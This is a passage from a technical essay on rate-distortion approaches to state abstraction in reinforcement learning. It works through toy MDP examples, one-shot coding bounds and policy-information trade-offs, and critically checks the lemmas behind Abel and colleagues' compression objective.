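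If the states are equally likely and share a label, the system should verify, and it loses 0.075 on average. If the clean state were more than three times as likely as the doubtful one, the system should act, and it would lose value only in the doubtful state. So the loss from giving a state a label still depends on which other states share that label.

Walsh removes this dependence by using actions as labels, as do Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn (2015) in *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes*. The regret d(s, a) is then known before any states are merged. This loses nothing, because a label affects the outcome only through the action the agent takes in response, and an action computed from a label can't carry more information about the state than the label does. The problem is also easier to solve, because choosing a probability for each action in each state is a convex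 problem, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the best solution. Shafieepoorfard and colleagues point out that choosing an encoder and a response together, for a given set of labels, is not convex even for a single decision.

Abel and colleagues considered using one abstract state per action and rejected it. They objected that it allows only lossless compression, is impossible if the expert acts at random, and can make learning harder. The first objection doesn't apply here, because recommendations may be wrong and the value lost counts as distortion.

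The penalty must still be defined for a state and an action, not for two states. If three equally likely states each have a different best action, and any other action lowers the value by 1, then merging two states loses 1/3 on average and merging all three loses 2/3. A tolerance of 1/3 allows any two to be merged, but not all three. Walsh therefore computes the loss for whole groups of states.

### Repeated decisions that leave the future alone

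In the four-state example, the agent acts repeatedly but its actions don't affect the transitions, so a wrong action reduces the immediate reward by 1 and leaves later rewards unchanged. If the starting state is uniformly distributed, the state at every later step is too. An agent that is wrong with probability D therefore loses D per step on average, for a total discounted loss of D/(1 − γ) = 10D, and value loss is a distortion in Shannon's sense.

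The rate-distortion function given earlier for this example can now be derived. Let X be the optimal action, A the recommended action and E an indicator of whether they differ. Then

I(S; A) ≥ I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A) = H(X) − H(E|A) ≥ H(X) − H(E) ≥ h(1/4) − h(D).

The first step holds because the state determines X. Once A is known, learning X is the same as learning whether A is wrong, so H(X|A) = H(E|A). Ignoring A can only increase the uncertainty about E. The last step holds because the probability of an error is at most D and h increases up to 1/2.

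An encoder reaches this limit if it uses the state only through X and if both recommendations are equally likely to be wrong. Let q be the frequency with which it recommends a. Action a is optimal three quarters of the time, so

q(1 − D) + (1 − q)D = 3/4, which gives q = (3/4 − D)/(1 − 2D).

At D = 0.1, the agent takes a with frequency 0.8125, the same value the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm converged to. The frequency reaches 1 at D = 1/4, and the agent always takes a from there on. So R(D) = h(1/4) − h(D) for D up to 1/4, and zero beyond.

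| Share of wrong actions, D | Value loss | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.730 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.342 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 |

The agent keeps 14 of the 15 units of value with 0.342 bits, 42% of what perfect behaviour needs. The first losses of value save the most bits per unit. Giving up the first 0.1 units saves 0.081 bits, while giving up the last 0.5 units saves only 0.089.

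The same reasoning works for any MDP in which actions don't affect transitions. The source is then the discounted share of time spent in each state, which depends on the starting state but not on the agent.

### Two doors in sequence

Most problems aren't like this. Suppose an agent must pass two doors to reach a reward of 1. The first opens only with action a and the second only with action b, and a wrong action at either door ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent with correct labels gets a discounted return of 0.9 from the first door.

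The agent loses 0.9 if the label at either door recommends the wrong action, and still only 0.9 if both labels do, because there is only one reward to lose. Fixed penalties cannot reproduce these losses, because each door's penalty, multiplied by its fixed probability, would have to contribute 0.9, and two wrong labels would then give a total of 1.8.

Merging states has the same effect. Let each door be red or blue with equal chance, where red doors open with action a and blue doors with action b. A label that hides the colour of the first door halves the agent's chance of getting through and lowers the value by 0.45. Hiding only the second door's colour gives the same loss. Hiding both leaves a one in four chance of getting through, and the loss is 0.675. The merge at the second door therefore adds a loss of 0.45 if the agent can see the first door's colour and 0.225 if it can't. It adds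 no loss if the agent's policy never opens the first door.

### Fixing either the penalty or the source

A short calculation shows where the extra 0.9 came from. Define the gap

g(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a),

the value lost by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. By the definition of Q*, g(s, a) is the expected value of V*(s) − R(s, a) − γV*(s′), where s′ is the next state. Now follow a policy π from s0, multiply the gap at step t by γᵗ and add up. The terms in V* cancel between neighbouring steps, except for the first, and the rewards add up to V^π(s0). So

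V*(s0) − V^π(s0) = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ g(s_t, a_t) ].

The value loss is the average of a fixed penalty over the states that the agent visits. An agent with both doors mislabelled never reaches the second one, so it incurs only the gap at the first, which is 0.9. Averaging the same gaps over the states of an expert who passes both doors gives 1.8.

One can also average over the states that an optimal policy π* visits:

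V*(s0) − V^π(s0) = E_π*[ Σ_t γᵗ ( Q^π(s_t, a_t) − V^π(s_t) ) ].

Here the source is fixed, but the penalty involves Q^π, which depends on everything the agent does later and therefore on all the other labels. In general, one can fix the penalty or the source but not both. Both can be fixed in the four-state example because no action affects where the agent goes next.

Shafieepoorfard and colleagues met the same obstacle in control problems with the goal of minimizing long-run average cost. They observe that an action affects both the present cost and what the controller will know about later states, so the present cost alone can't serve as the distortion. They therefore pick a candidate for the long-run distribution of states and consider only policies that preserve it. The distortion becomes the present cost plus the expected value of a function h at the next state, where h works like a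 value function and is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the distribution be preserved.

For each candidate, this is a proper rate-distortion problem, and with unlimited information it reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation. But the policy that solves it may not preserve the candidate distribution, which has to be checked separately. The method also requires a search over all the candidates. The authors call the discounted case, the usual one in reinforcement learning, more difficult. Walsh leaves the extension from regret in one decision to long-run value loss as an open problem.

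### A source that moves with the agent

Abel and colleagues fix the source by assuming that the expert controls the MDP. This works well until the agent takes over.

An agent walks along a path with a ditch beside it and earns 1 for each step on the path. On the path, action a keeps it there and b takes it into the ditch. In the ditch, a keeps it there and b takes it back. The expert always takes a and never enters the ditch, so a single label for both states uses no bits and appears to lose no value. But if the agent takes the wrong action once in a hundred steps, perhaps to explore, the single label does lose value. It then stays in the ditch for a hundred steps at a time on average, and with γ = 0.99 its expected discounted return is about 67 out of a possible 100. If the ditch has its own label, the agent usually leaves at once and the return is about 99. The expert's state distribution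 gives no reason to add this label because it puts no weight on the ditch.

In a supplement to their paper, Abel and colleagues bound how far the source, the distribution over states, can move when the policy changes. For two policies, let Δ be the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, taken in the state where that sum is largest. After t steps, the distributions over states differ by at most tΔ, because each step adds at most Δ. Averaging over t with the discount weights gives a bound of Δγ/(1 − γ). Two distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this scale, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is uninformative once Δ exceeds about 0.02. Two deterministic policies that disagree in even one state have Δ = 2.

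They also ran an experiment with the agent in control, in Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid that walls divide into four connected rooms. They ran their deterministic algorithm, DIBS, for several rounds, each time using the state distribution of the agent's current policy as the source. They ran 100 trials, and when β was above 1, the agent's distribution always came close to the expert's quickly. They were surprised by this and had no proof that it must happen. The algorithm could still use the expert's action probabilities in every state, so the agent had guidance even where the expert rarely goes.

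*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) also resets the source as the agent learns. Its source is the agent's current knowledge of the environment instead of the state, and each period has its own rate-distortion function. This makes each period's problem well-posed, but solving the problems one after another might not give the best trade-off for the whole sequence.

Other source distributions don't rely on the expert. A uniform distribution covers the ditch, but it also uses bits on states that no sensible agent would enter. Rosas uses a uniform distribution over state-action pairs in his experiments, though his method also accepts a replay distribution, a record of what the agent has encountered so far. A replay distribution includes the ditch once the agent has fallen in, but it also reflects the agent's earlier policies, and therefore its earlier labels.

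All of these sources give averages, whereas the bounds for ε-abstractions hold from every starting state. If s4 is rare, merging it with the other states reduces value only slightly on average, but an agent that starts there loses 1 immediately. An average still limits serious mistakes to some extent. Walsh shows that if the average regret is ε, mistakes in states where every mistake loses at least m have a total probability of at most ε/m. With an average regret of 0.01, mistakes that lose 1 can make up at most 1% of decisions. A guarantee for every state requires a source that gives every state some weight, and Rosas shows that this guarantee weakens as the smallest weight shrinks.

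### Substitutes for value loss

Because value loss isn't generally a fixed penalty, researchers use substitutes. The table shows them for two groupings of the four-state example, each of which requires 0.811 bits. One groups s1, s2 and s3, which is harmless, and the other groups s1, s2 and s4. Each figure is an average over the four states. For the two measures that compare states with each other, s1 represents its group. The expert used to compute the KL divergence acts optimally except that it picks an action at random 5% of the time.

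| Distortion | What one must know first | Is the penalty fixed? | s1, s2, s3 together | s1, s2, s4 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in Q* for the recommended action | Q* | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Largest difference in Q* between two states | Q* | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bisimulation distance | Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence from the expert | The expert's action probabilities | Only once the policy on the labels is fixed | 0 | 0.57 bits |
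| Value loss | The value of the resulting policy | Not in general | 0 | 2.5 |

The gap in Q* comes closest to value loss. It is exact when averaged over the agent's own states, and in this example multiplying it by 10 gives the value loss. Averaged over an expert's states, it counts both doors when only one reward could be lost, and it leaves out the ditch. It also requires Q*, so the problem must already have been solved. Comparing Q* between states requires the same knowledge and does worse, because it treats the extra reward in s3 as a reason to keep that state separate.

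Rosas computes bisimulation distance from known rewards and transition probabilities before compression begins, so it requires a model but not a solution. The distance doesn't depend on the labels or the policy, so it meets the requirement of a fixed penalty between pairs of states. It is also conservative, since states a small distance apart can't differ much in Q*. But it ranks the two groupings in the wrong order. Of all the ways to divide the four states between two labels, putting s1, s2 and s4 together has the smallest average distance, so a better optimiser would only find this grouping more reliably, even though it loses more value.

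The KL divergence can be computed without knowing the rewards or transitions, so it suits an agent that can observe an expert but doesn't know the expert's goal. The penalty for giving a state a particular label depends on which other states share that label, because the label's policy is an average over all of them. Abel and colleagues kept the divergence finite in their experiments by having the expert take a random action 5% of the time. Such an expert would also sometimes fall into the ditch, where it would spend about 2.5% of its time and demonstrate how to get out.

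The main weakness of the divergence is that it ignores how much reward the agent loses. Suppose that in the four-state example b also earns 1 in s1 and s2, so both actions are equally good there, and that the expert takes a in s1 and b in s2, apart from its random actions. If the agent uses the expert's policy for s2 in s1, the divergence is 5.02 bits, but the agent loses no reward. Preserving the expert's arbitrary choices also raises the rate. Without the random actions, the expert takes each action in two of the four states, so copying it exactly requires 1 bit. Optimal behaviour requires only 0.5 bits, because the agent can toss a coin in s1 and s2.

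A tiny divergence can also accompany a large loss of value. On the path beside the ditch, the expert always takes action a and the agent takes it 99 times in 100, a divergence of 0.0145 bits. With a single label, the agent loses a third of its value. This loss is more than twice the maximum given by Abel and colleagues' bound linking divergence to value, because the proof of the bound leaves out losses carried over from later states.

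## What the bits measure, and what else could be compressed

The distortion measure determines what an abstraction loses, but its savings depend on whether the bits represent memory, messages or channel capacity. These savings can differ by orders of magnitude for the same abstraction.

### Three measures of size

A warehouse robot might drive normally 99% of the time and spend the other 1% in one of 1,024 equally likely faults, each of which needs its own response. An abstraction with one label for normal driving and one for each fault has 1,025 labels, but their entropy is only h(0.01) + 0.01 × 10 = 0.181 bits. An abstraction with four equally likely labels has an entropy of 2 bits. The robot's abstraction therefore has about 256 times as many labels as the four-label one, but about one-eleventh of the entropy.

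Entropy barely reflects how large a table of values a robot needs or how long it takes to learn those values by trial and error. The table's size depends on the number of labels. A robot with four actions that stores a value for each label and action needs 4,100 entries. To learn them by trial and error, it has to try its actions under each label separately, and any particular fault occurs only once in about 100,000 steps.

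If the robot reports its labels one at a time to a remote controller, the average message can't be shorter than the entropy of the labels, which is 0.181 bits. With codewords of equal length, each report takes 11 bits. A code with one bit for normal driving and 11 bits for each fault averages 1.1 bits. The best code for single labels, a Huffman code, exceeds the entropy by less than one bit. Encoding many labels together brings the average per label down towards 0.181 bits, or lower still if successive labels are related.

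If the robot has 1,024 labels for normal driving and picks one of them at random at each step, the label's entropy rises to 10.08 bits and the table nearly doubles in size, but the mutual information between state and label stays at 0.181 bits. Mutual information is the right measure when a noisy channel connects the robot's sensors to the part that chooses actions. If the channel has a capacity of C bits per use, the label that comes out can carry at most C bits about the state.

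With K labels, the three measures always satisfy

I(S; Sφ) ≤ H(Sφ) ≤ log K.

### An agent cannot wait

Shannon's theorem shows that a sender can achieve the rate R(D) by encoding a long run of states together. An agent has to act in each state before it sees the next one, so it would decode such a message too late to use most of it.

In the four-state example, delay is the only thing that keeps a sender from getting as close as desired to the R(D) curve of the last section. The theorem assumes independent draws, and the optimal actions are independent from step to step if the first state is uniformly distributed. The states themselves are not independent, since s1 never leads to s4, and knowing the current state reduces the average number of bits needed to learn the next one from 2 to 1.75. After s4, the next state is uniform. If we know only that the last state was not s4, then s1, s2 and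 s3 are equally likely, and averaging their transition probabilities again gives a uniform next state. Past optimal actions therefore don't help predict the next one.

A deterministic abstraction that acts at every step has far fewer options. Groupings of four equally likely states can have an entropy of 0, 0.811, 1, 1.5 or 2 bits. With 0.811 bits the agent makes no mistakes, and with 0 bits it always takes action a and loses 0.25 per step. No grouping has an entropy between these two, and groupings with more bits offer no further gain.

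One reply is to let the encoder be random. For an error rate of 0.1, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm found an encoder that works one state at a time and has a mutual information of 0.342 bits, exactly on the curve. If the randomness is noise in the agent's sensor, 0.342 bits fairly describes how much the sensor conveys. But if the agent has to store or send the labels, the number of bits it needs depends on their entropy, which is h(0.1875) = 0.696 bits. The agent can reduce this entropy by making all of its mistakes in s4, where it recommends b with probability 0.6 and a otherwise. The label "b" then has a frequency of 0.15, and the entropy falls to 0.610 bits, still well above 0.342.

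Sharing the random choice helps more. Suppose the encoder and the part of the agent that acts see the same biased coin flip at each step. With probability 0.6 they use the exact label, and with probability 0.4 the agent takes action a without looking at any label. Overall, the agent is wrong a tenth of the time and uses 0.6 × 0.811 = 0.487 bits per step on average. The shared coin is a mild assumption, since both parts belong to the same agent.

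No scheme with a shared coin can use fewer bits at this error rate. Flamich, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding*, define a quantity that makes this easy to check. For a label z, let w_z(ℓ) be the probability, over states, that p(z|s)/p(z) is at least ℓ. The functional information is

I_F = −Σ_z p(z) ∫ w_z(ℓ) log w_z(ℓ) dℓ,

and it is a lower bound on the entropy of the labels given the shared randomness, for any scheme that reproduces the encoder p(z|s). In the example, we can assume that the encoder treats s1, s2 and s3 alike. Then w_a equals 1 up to p(a|s4)/p(a), then 3/4 up to p(a|s1)/p(a), and 0 beyond. Only the middle stretch contributes to the integral. The same reasoning for b gives

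I_F = [p(a|s1) − p(a|s4)] × 0.811.

For an encoder with error rate D, the bracket is smallest when all the errors occur in s4. Its value is then 1 − 4D, so the minimum is 0.811 × (1 − 4D), and the coin achieves it.

| Share of wrong actions | Long runs encoded together | One step at a time, shared coin | One step at a time, encoder's own coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 0.01 | 0.730 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
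| 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.487 | 0.610 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 | 0.162 | 0.286 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shape of the trade-off between bits and errors also changes. When the sender can wait, the first errors save the most bits, and allowing one wrong action in a hundred saves 0.081 bits. An agent that acts at once with a shared coin saves 0.032 bits for the first wrong action per hundred and the same for each further one. If only the encoder sees the coin, the first saves 0.016 bits and later ones save more. So an agent that encodes each state separately has less reason to accept a few errors than a rate-distortion curve seems to suggest.

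R(D) is still a valid lower limit, but such an agent can't count on reaching it.

### Guarantees for coding one state at a time

Researchers have asked how far above the limit a single-use code has to be in general. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, prove that for any random encoder there is a source of shared randomness, independent of the state, with which the encoder's label can be computed from the state and whose use brings the entropy of the label down to at most

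I + log(I + 1) + 4,

where I is the mutual information between state and label.

Their construction gives each label z an independent random number E_z, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The encoder and receiver share these numbers. In state s, the encoder picks the label with the smallest E_z/p(z|s), which selects z with probability p(z|s) by a standard property of exponential variables. The receiver can rank the labels by E_z/p(z) without access to s, so the encoder needs to send only the rank of the label it picked. That label is usually near the top of the list when the state makes little difference, but it may be far down, making the message long, when the state makes it much more likely than usual.

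To apply this to lossy compression without shared randomness, Li and El Gamal fix the random numbers in advance. Two sets of numbers, used in the right proportions, do at least as well as the average over all sets. Mixing them costs at most one more bit, and rounding codewords to whole bits costs at most another. The resulting code has an average length of at most about

R(D) + log(R(D) + 1) + 6.

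In the four-state example with D = 0.1, this guarantee is 6.77 bits, more than three times the 2 bits that identify the state exactly. Even at a rate of zero, it is 6 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) has since improved the bound on entropy with shared randomness to I + log(I + 2) + 1. For the encoder with I = 0.342 bits, the new bound is 2.57 bits, still more than the 2 bits needed to send the state.

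Li and El Gamal show with an example that some encoders need the logarithmic term, but it matters less as the rate grows. If an agent has to keep 1,000 bits about a camera image, their guarantee adds 16 bits, or 1.6%. So the objection from block coding is serious for abstractions with a handful of labels but minor for rich observations.

When Li and El Gamal's code encodes *n* states together, it spreads the extra bits over all of them, so the guaranteed length per state is at most R(D) + [log(nR(D) + 1) + 6]/n. A simpler method is to send the exact label on three steps out of five, at one bit each, and take *a* on the others. This uses 0.6 bits per step on average, has no delay, and also has an average error rate of 0.1. The guarantee first improves on this at *n* = 39, where the agent would have to choose 38 actions before it could read the message. Real codes can do better than the guarantee,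 but no code can remove the delay that comes from encoding future states.

### Compressing the policy

An agent can also economise on how much its actions reveal about the state, I(S; A), instead of how much its labels do. If the actions depend only on the labels, then

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; Sφ).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. To prove it, expand the information that label and action together give about the state in two ways:

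I(S; Sφ, A) = I(S; Sφ) + I(S; A|Sφ) = I(S; A) + I(S; Sφ|A).

Once the label is known, the action gives no further information about the state, so I(S; A|Sφ) = 0. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S; Sφ|A) ≥ 0, and the inequality follows.

The difference between the two sides, I(S; Sφ|A), is the information the label gives about the state beyond what the action already gives. If an optimal agent in the four-state example merges states by Q*-equivalence, its labels carry 1.5 bits and its actions carry 0.811. The remaining 0.689 bits distinguish s3 from s1 and s2, although the agent takes the same action in all three states. The two sides are equal when the agent takes a different action for each label.

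Rubin, Shamir and Tishby proposed a trade-off between reward and the information in a policy in *Trading Value and Information in MDPs* (2012). Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, present this kind of trade-off as a recursion. The agent starts with a default distribution over actions, ρ(a), and pays for departing from it. With log[π(a|s)/ρ(a)] as the price of an action, the best achievable value minus the cost of information, called the free energy, satisfies

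F(s) = max_π Σ_a π(a|s) { Q_F(s, a) − (1/β) log [π(a|s)/ρ(a)] },

Q_F(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) F(s′).

This is the Bellman equation with one extra term. Q_F includes both the reward the agent will earn and the information its later decisions will require, so leading to states with simple decisions improves an action's value.

The maximisation has an exact solution. Define

N(s) = Σ_a ρ(a) 2^(β Q_F(s, a)).

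The sum to be maximised equals (1/β) log N(s) minus 1/β times the divergence of π from the policy

π(a|s) = ρ(a) 2^(β Q_F(s, a)) / N(s).

The divergence is zero when π is this policy, so it is optimal and F(s) = (1/β) log N(s). Starting from any values of F, one computes Q_F, then N, then the new F, and repeats until the values converge. As β approaches 0, the agent follows its default distribution, and as β grows without limit, it approaches optimal behaviour.

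Larsson and colleagues also choose the default distribution ρ. For a distribution p(s) over states, the policy's average divergence from ρ is smallest when ρ(a) is the overall frequency of action a, and that minimum is I(S; A). If Q_F is held fixed, alternately updating the policy and ρ is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with actions as labels. In a sequential problem, however, Q_F changes with the policy. They also keep p(s) fixed, so the problem that the state distribution changes with the agent's policy remains.

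In the four-state example, the actions don't affect the next state, so the better action's Q_F exceeds the other's by exactly 1 in every state. With β = log 9, the method therefore makes the same choices as the earlier Blahut-Arimoto encoder, with an error rate of 0.1. This policy has an average value of 14 and uses 0.342 bits per step, a discounted total of 3.42 bits, so its free energy is 14 − 3.42/3.17 = 12.92. Always taking action a has a value of 12.5 and uses no information, so its free energy is also 12.5. The optimal policy has a value of 15 but uses 8.11 bits in total, so at this β its free energy is 12.44, slightly lower than that of always taking action a.

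A policy whose actions carry little information about the state does not necessarily make the problem smaller. The recursion still computes F for every original state. An agent that always takes the same action has I(S; A) = 0 even if it keeps a separate label for each of a million states. Using the policy's actions as labels would give an abstraction, but only after solving the original problem. Penalising I(S; A) suits an agent for which carrying out distinct responses takes the most resources. An agent that is short of memory, or of experience under each label, needs a limit on the labels themselves.

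Policy information also depends on how the actions are named. If we exchange the names of a and b in s4, the optimal agent always takes "a" and I(S; A) falls from 0.811 bits to zero, although the problem is the same. Best-action equivalence has the same weakness. Abstractions that match different actions in different states avoid it. A related problem arises when some actions are unavailable in some states. A policy with few bits tends to use the same actions everywhere, including where they are impossible, so Larsson and colleagues add a penalty that steers the default distribution away from such actions.

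### Compressing what the agent has to learn

So far, the agent has known the MDP, and the uncertainty has been about which state it is in. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) consider an agent that knows its current state but not the rewards or transition probabilities. The source is now the agent's belief about which MDP it faces, and the compressed version is a simpler MDP to learn instead. They contrast this with using rate-distortion theory for state abstraction and with limiting the information in a policy.

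Information about the MDP is different from information about the current state. Suppose an agent knows everything about the four-state example except which action is better in s4, and thinks both equally likely. It has one bit to learn about the MDP, and it has to learn it only once. After that, it has no uncertainty about the MDP, but it still needs 0.811 bits about the state at every step to act without mistakes.

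Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with an environment made up of many smaller MDPs that run in parallel. Rewards are at most 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. Posterior sampling, a standard method, draws one MDP from the agent's beliefs at the start of each episode and follows that MDP's optimal policy throughout the episode. An agent using this method keeps trying to learn every component, including those that can hardly affect its reward. An agent that tolerates some distortion can skip learning those minor components.

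Their distortion compares the two models by the updates they produce. For a policy π and a value function V, let B_M V(s) be the expected reward plus the expected V of the next state, computed with model M. The distortion between the true model M and a substitute M̂ is

d(M, M̂) = max [B_M V(s) − B_M̂ V(s)]²,

where the maximum is over all states and over chosen sets of policies and value functions. In each episode, their algorithm draws an MDP from the agent's beliefs, replaces it with a compressed one by means of the encoder that achieves R(D), and follows the compressed MDP's optimal policy.

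Over K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, Arumugam and Van Roy bound the agent's total expected regret relative to optimal behaviour by

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D.

Here R(D) is the rate under the agent's initial beliefs. The first term bounds the loss from learning the simplified MDP. It grows with the square root of K, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term bounds the loss from the simplification itself, and it stays at 2H√D in every episode. To keep it to 1% of H, the largest possible return, the agent needs D = 0.000025. At D = 1/4 the second term reaches H, so the bound allows the agent to lose the entire return.

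The constant Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which is the squared regret in an episode (measured in the compressed MDP) divided by the information the agent gains about that MDP. Under this limit, an agent can't lose much reward without learning something about the compressed MDP. Arumugam and Van Roy assume the limit exists and leave its proof to later work, so the bound depends on that assumption.

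They also define a distortion that compares only the optimal values Q* of the two models. When D = 0, the compressed model depends on the true one only through Q*, so by the data-processing inequality it needs no more bits than Q* does. For finite MDPs, this reduces their bound's dependence on the number of states from |S| to √|S|, ignoring logarithmic factors.

All of these compressed models keep the original states. In an appendix, Arumugam and Van Roy let the substitute be an abstract MDP whose states are a fixed number Z of labels, and a map φ assigns each original state to a label. The distortion is the largest squared difference between Q*(s, a) in the true MDP and Q*(φ(s), a) in the abstract one. They conjecture a regret bound of the same form. Its rate would grow roughly as Z²|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, and would not depend on the number of original states.

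There are two reasons to be cautious about the conjecture. The distortion is defined using the worst map in the allowed set, but the algorithm uses the best one, so a single bad map could make the distortion large even when a good one is available. The rate also counts only the information in the abstract MDP. The algorithm chooses φ by comparing that MDP with the full one it drew from the agent's beliefs, and this choice can depend on a great deal of information. Assigning each of |S| states to one of Z labels can take up to |S| log Z bits, which in a large environment may be far more than the abstract model requires.

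## Compressing states to match an expert: the objective and its bound

Abel and colleagues compress the state itself and judge the result against an expert whose policy πE determines which states occur. The agent is an apprentice that can observe the expert's actions but doesn't know the rewards.

### Counting labels against value

Their objective adds the number of labels to the value the agent gives up relative to the expert:

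J(φ) = |Sφ| + β E[V^πE(s) − V^πφ(s)].

β is the number of extra labels worth accepting to gain one unit of value. In the four-state example with an optimal expert, using a single label loses 2.5 units of value, so J = 1 + 2.5β. Using two labels, one for s1, s2 and s3 and one for s4, loses nothing, so J = 2. Two labels are therefore better than one when β exceeds 0.4. A third label would only increase J, since there is no loss left to remove.

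The average is over the distribution of states the expert visits. Abel and colleagues call this the stationary distribution, but they define it as the discounted number of visits from a given start state, so states visited early count more than those visited late. The two distributions match only if the start state is drawn from the expert's long-run distribution.

J does not account for any of the objections that Abel and colleagues raised to using one label per action. Every MDP has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Labelling each state with that action takes at most |A| labels, where |A| is the number of actions, and no policy based on other labels earns more reward. J can therefore always be minimized with at most |A| labels, and the only remaining choice is how many to use up to that limit.

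An expert who randomly mixes several actions is still hard to learn from, because an apprentice can see the mix but can't tell which action is best without knowing the rewards. J also doesn't measure how much the labels help an agent learn. Two abstractions with the same number of labels and the same value loss have the same J, even if an agent would learn much faster with one of them.

### The replacement objective

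Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise J, and an apprentice couldn't even compute it, because the values depend on the rewards. They minimise a different quantity:

Ĵ(φ) = H(Sφ) + β E[KL(πE(·|s) ‖ πφ(·|φ(s)))].

This objective is the deterministic information bottleneck with the expert's action as the variable to predict. It uses the entropy of the labels in place of their number, and the divergence between the expert's policy and the abstract policy in place of the value loss. For random abstractions, the mutual information I(S; Sφ) replaces the entropy. The abstract policy for a label is the average of the expert's policies in the states that share it, weighted by how often the expert visits them.

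The weights called β in J and Ĵ aren't comparable, because β converts value into labels in J and divergence into bits in Ĵ. In the four-state example, with an expert who picks an action at random 5% of the time, a single label has no entropy and an average divergence of 0.662 bits. The two harmless labels have an entropy of 0.811 bits and no divergence. Under Ĵ, a second label is therefore worth adding only when β exceeds 1.23, whereas under J it is worth adding from 0.4. Multiplying every reward by ten lowers J's threshold to 0.04 but leaves Ĵ's at 1.23, because Ĵ doesn't depend on the rewards.

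### The theorem that connects them

The main theorem of the 2019 paper is that a function of Ĵ is an upper bound on J. It rests on two lemmas, one for each term. Together they give

|Sφ|_δ + β E[V^πE(s) − V^πφ(s)] ≤ H(Sφ)/(δ log(1/δ)) + β √(2k) VMAX,

where k is the average divergence and VMAX = RMAX/(1 − γ) is the most any policy could earn. |Sφ|_δ is the number of labels that occur with probability greater than a threshold δ, so the theorem ignores rare labels, which J counts in full.

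The right-hand side depends on H(Sφ) and k separately, not on their weighted sum, and the proof stops there. The missing step is easy. Since neither term of Ĵ is negative, H(Sφ) is at most Ĵ and k is at most Ĵ/β, so the right-hand side is at most

Ĵ/(δ log(1/δ)) + VMAX √(2βĴ).

This increases with Ĵ, so if the two lemmas were correct, reducing Ĵ would reduce a valid limit on J.

In 2020 Abel restated both lemmas with essentially the same proofs, but wrote the value term of the theorem as 2β·VMAX·k, without the square root. The proof doesn't support this version, and an example with a single decision refutes it. Suppose one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The expert takes the better action with probability 0.6 and the agent picks by tossing a fair coin, so the agent's expected reward is 0.1 lower than the expert's. The divergence is 0.020 in natural logarithms, so the bound is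 0.20 with the square root but only 0.04 without it, which is less than the actual loss.

### How many labels a given entropy allows

Lemma 1 is the claim that

|Sφ|_δ ≤ H(Sφ)/(δ log(1/δ)).

To prove it, Abel and colleagues look for the distribution that has the most labels for a given entropy. They take this to be one in which every label has probability δ, so each label adds δ log(1/δ) to the entropy.

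If all states share one label, the entropy is zero and the lemma becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false. The theorem also fails when the expert behaves the same way in every state, because one label then matches the expert exactly, so J is 1 while the supposed upper bound is 0.

The proof doesn't account for very common labels. A label with probability p adds p log(1/p) to the entropy, which is close to zero when p is near 1 as well as when p is near 0. A dominant label therefore adds one to the label count but almost nothing to the entropy, so the lemma can fail even with two labels. If their probabilities are 0.985 and 0.015, the entropy is 0.112 bits, and with δ = 0.01 the lemma's upper bound is only 1.69 labels.

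Adding 1 to the right-hand side repairs the lemma for any δ up to 1/4, though Abel and colleagues don't make this correction. The function p log(1/p) is concave and equals 1/2 at p = 1/2. When δ is at most 1/4, δ log(1/δ) is at most 1/2, so any label with a probability between δ and 1/2 adds at least δ log(1/δ) to the entropy. At most one label can have a probability above 1/2. Therefore

|Sφ|_δ ≤ 1 + H(Sφ)/(δ log(1/δ)).

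The extra 1 is the same for every abstraction, so it doesn't change which abstraction has the smallest bound.

The bound's looseness matters more. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits, and for that entropy the repaired bound with δ = 0.01 is 31 labels. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the original bound can exceed the true number of labels by a factor of roughly 1/δ, and they also found it loose in their experiments.

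A larger δ tightens the bound but leaves more labels out of the count. The warehouse robot of the last section has 1,025 labels, but with δ = 0.01 only the one for normal driving counts. Each fault has a probability of 1 in 102,400, so δ has to be below that for the fault labels to count. With δ just below that value, the bound is about 1,113, close to the true 1,025. The lemma is therefore most useful when nearly all the labels have a probability close to δ, and a user has to consider those probabilities when choosing δ.

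### From divergence to value

Lemma 2 is the claim that if the divergence between two policies averages at most k over some distribution of states, then their values, averaged over the same distribution, differ by at most √(2k)·VMAX. Abel and colleagues point out that this bound is uninformative once k reaches 1/2, because it is then at least VMAX. From here on, k is in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

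The proof starts by bounding the value difference in a state s by

Σ_a |πE(a|s) − πφ(a|s)| × (R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) |V^πE(s′) − V^πφ(s′)|).

It then replaces the expression in brackets by VMAX and converts the difference between the policies into a divergence. The first step is where it fails. If both policies behave the same way in s, every term of the sum is zero, so their values in s would have to be equal. But the policies may differ in a later state, and then their values in s differ too. The correct expansion is

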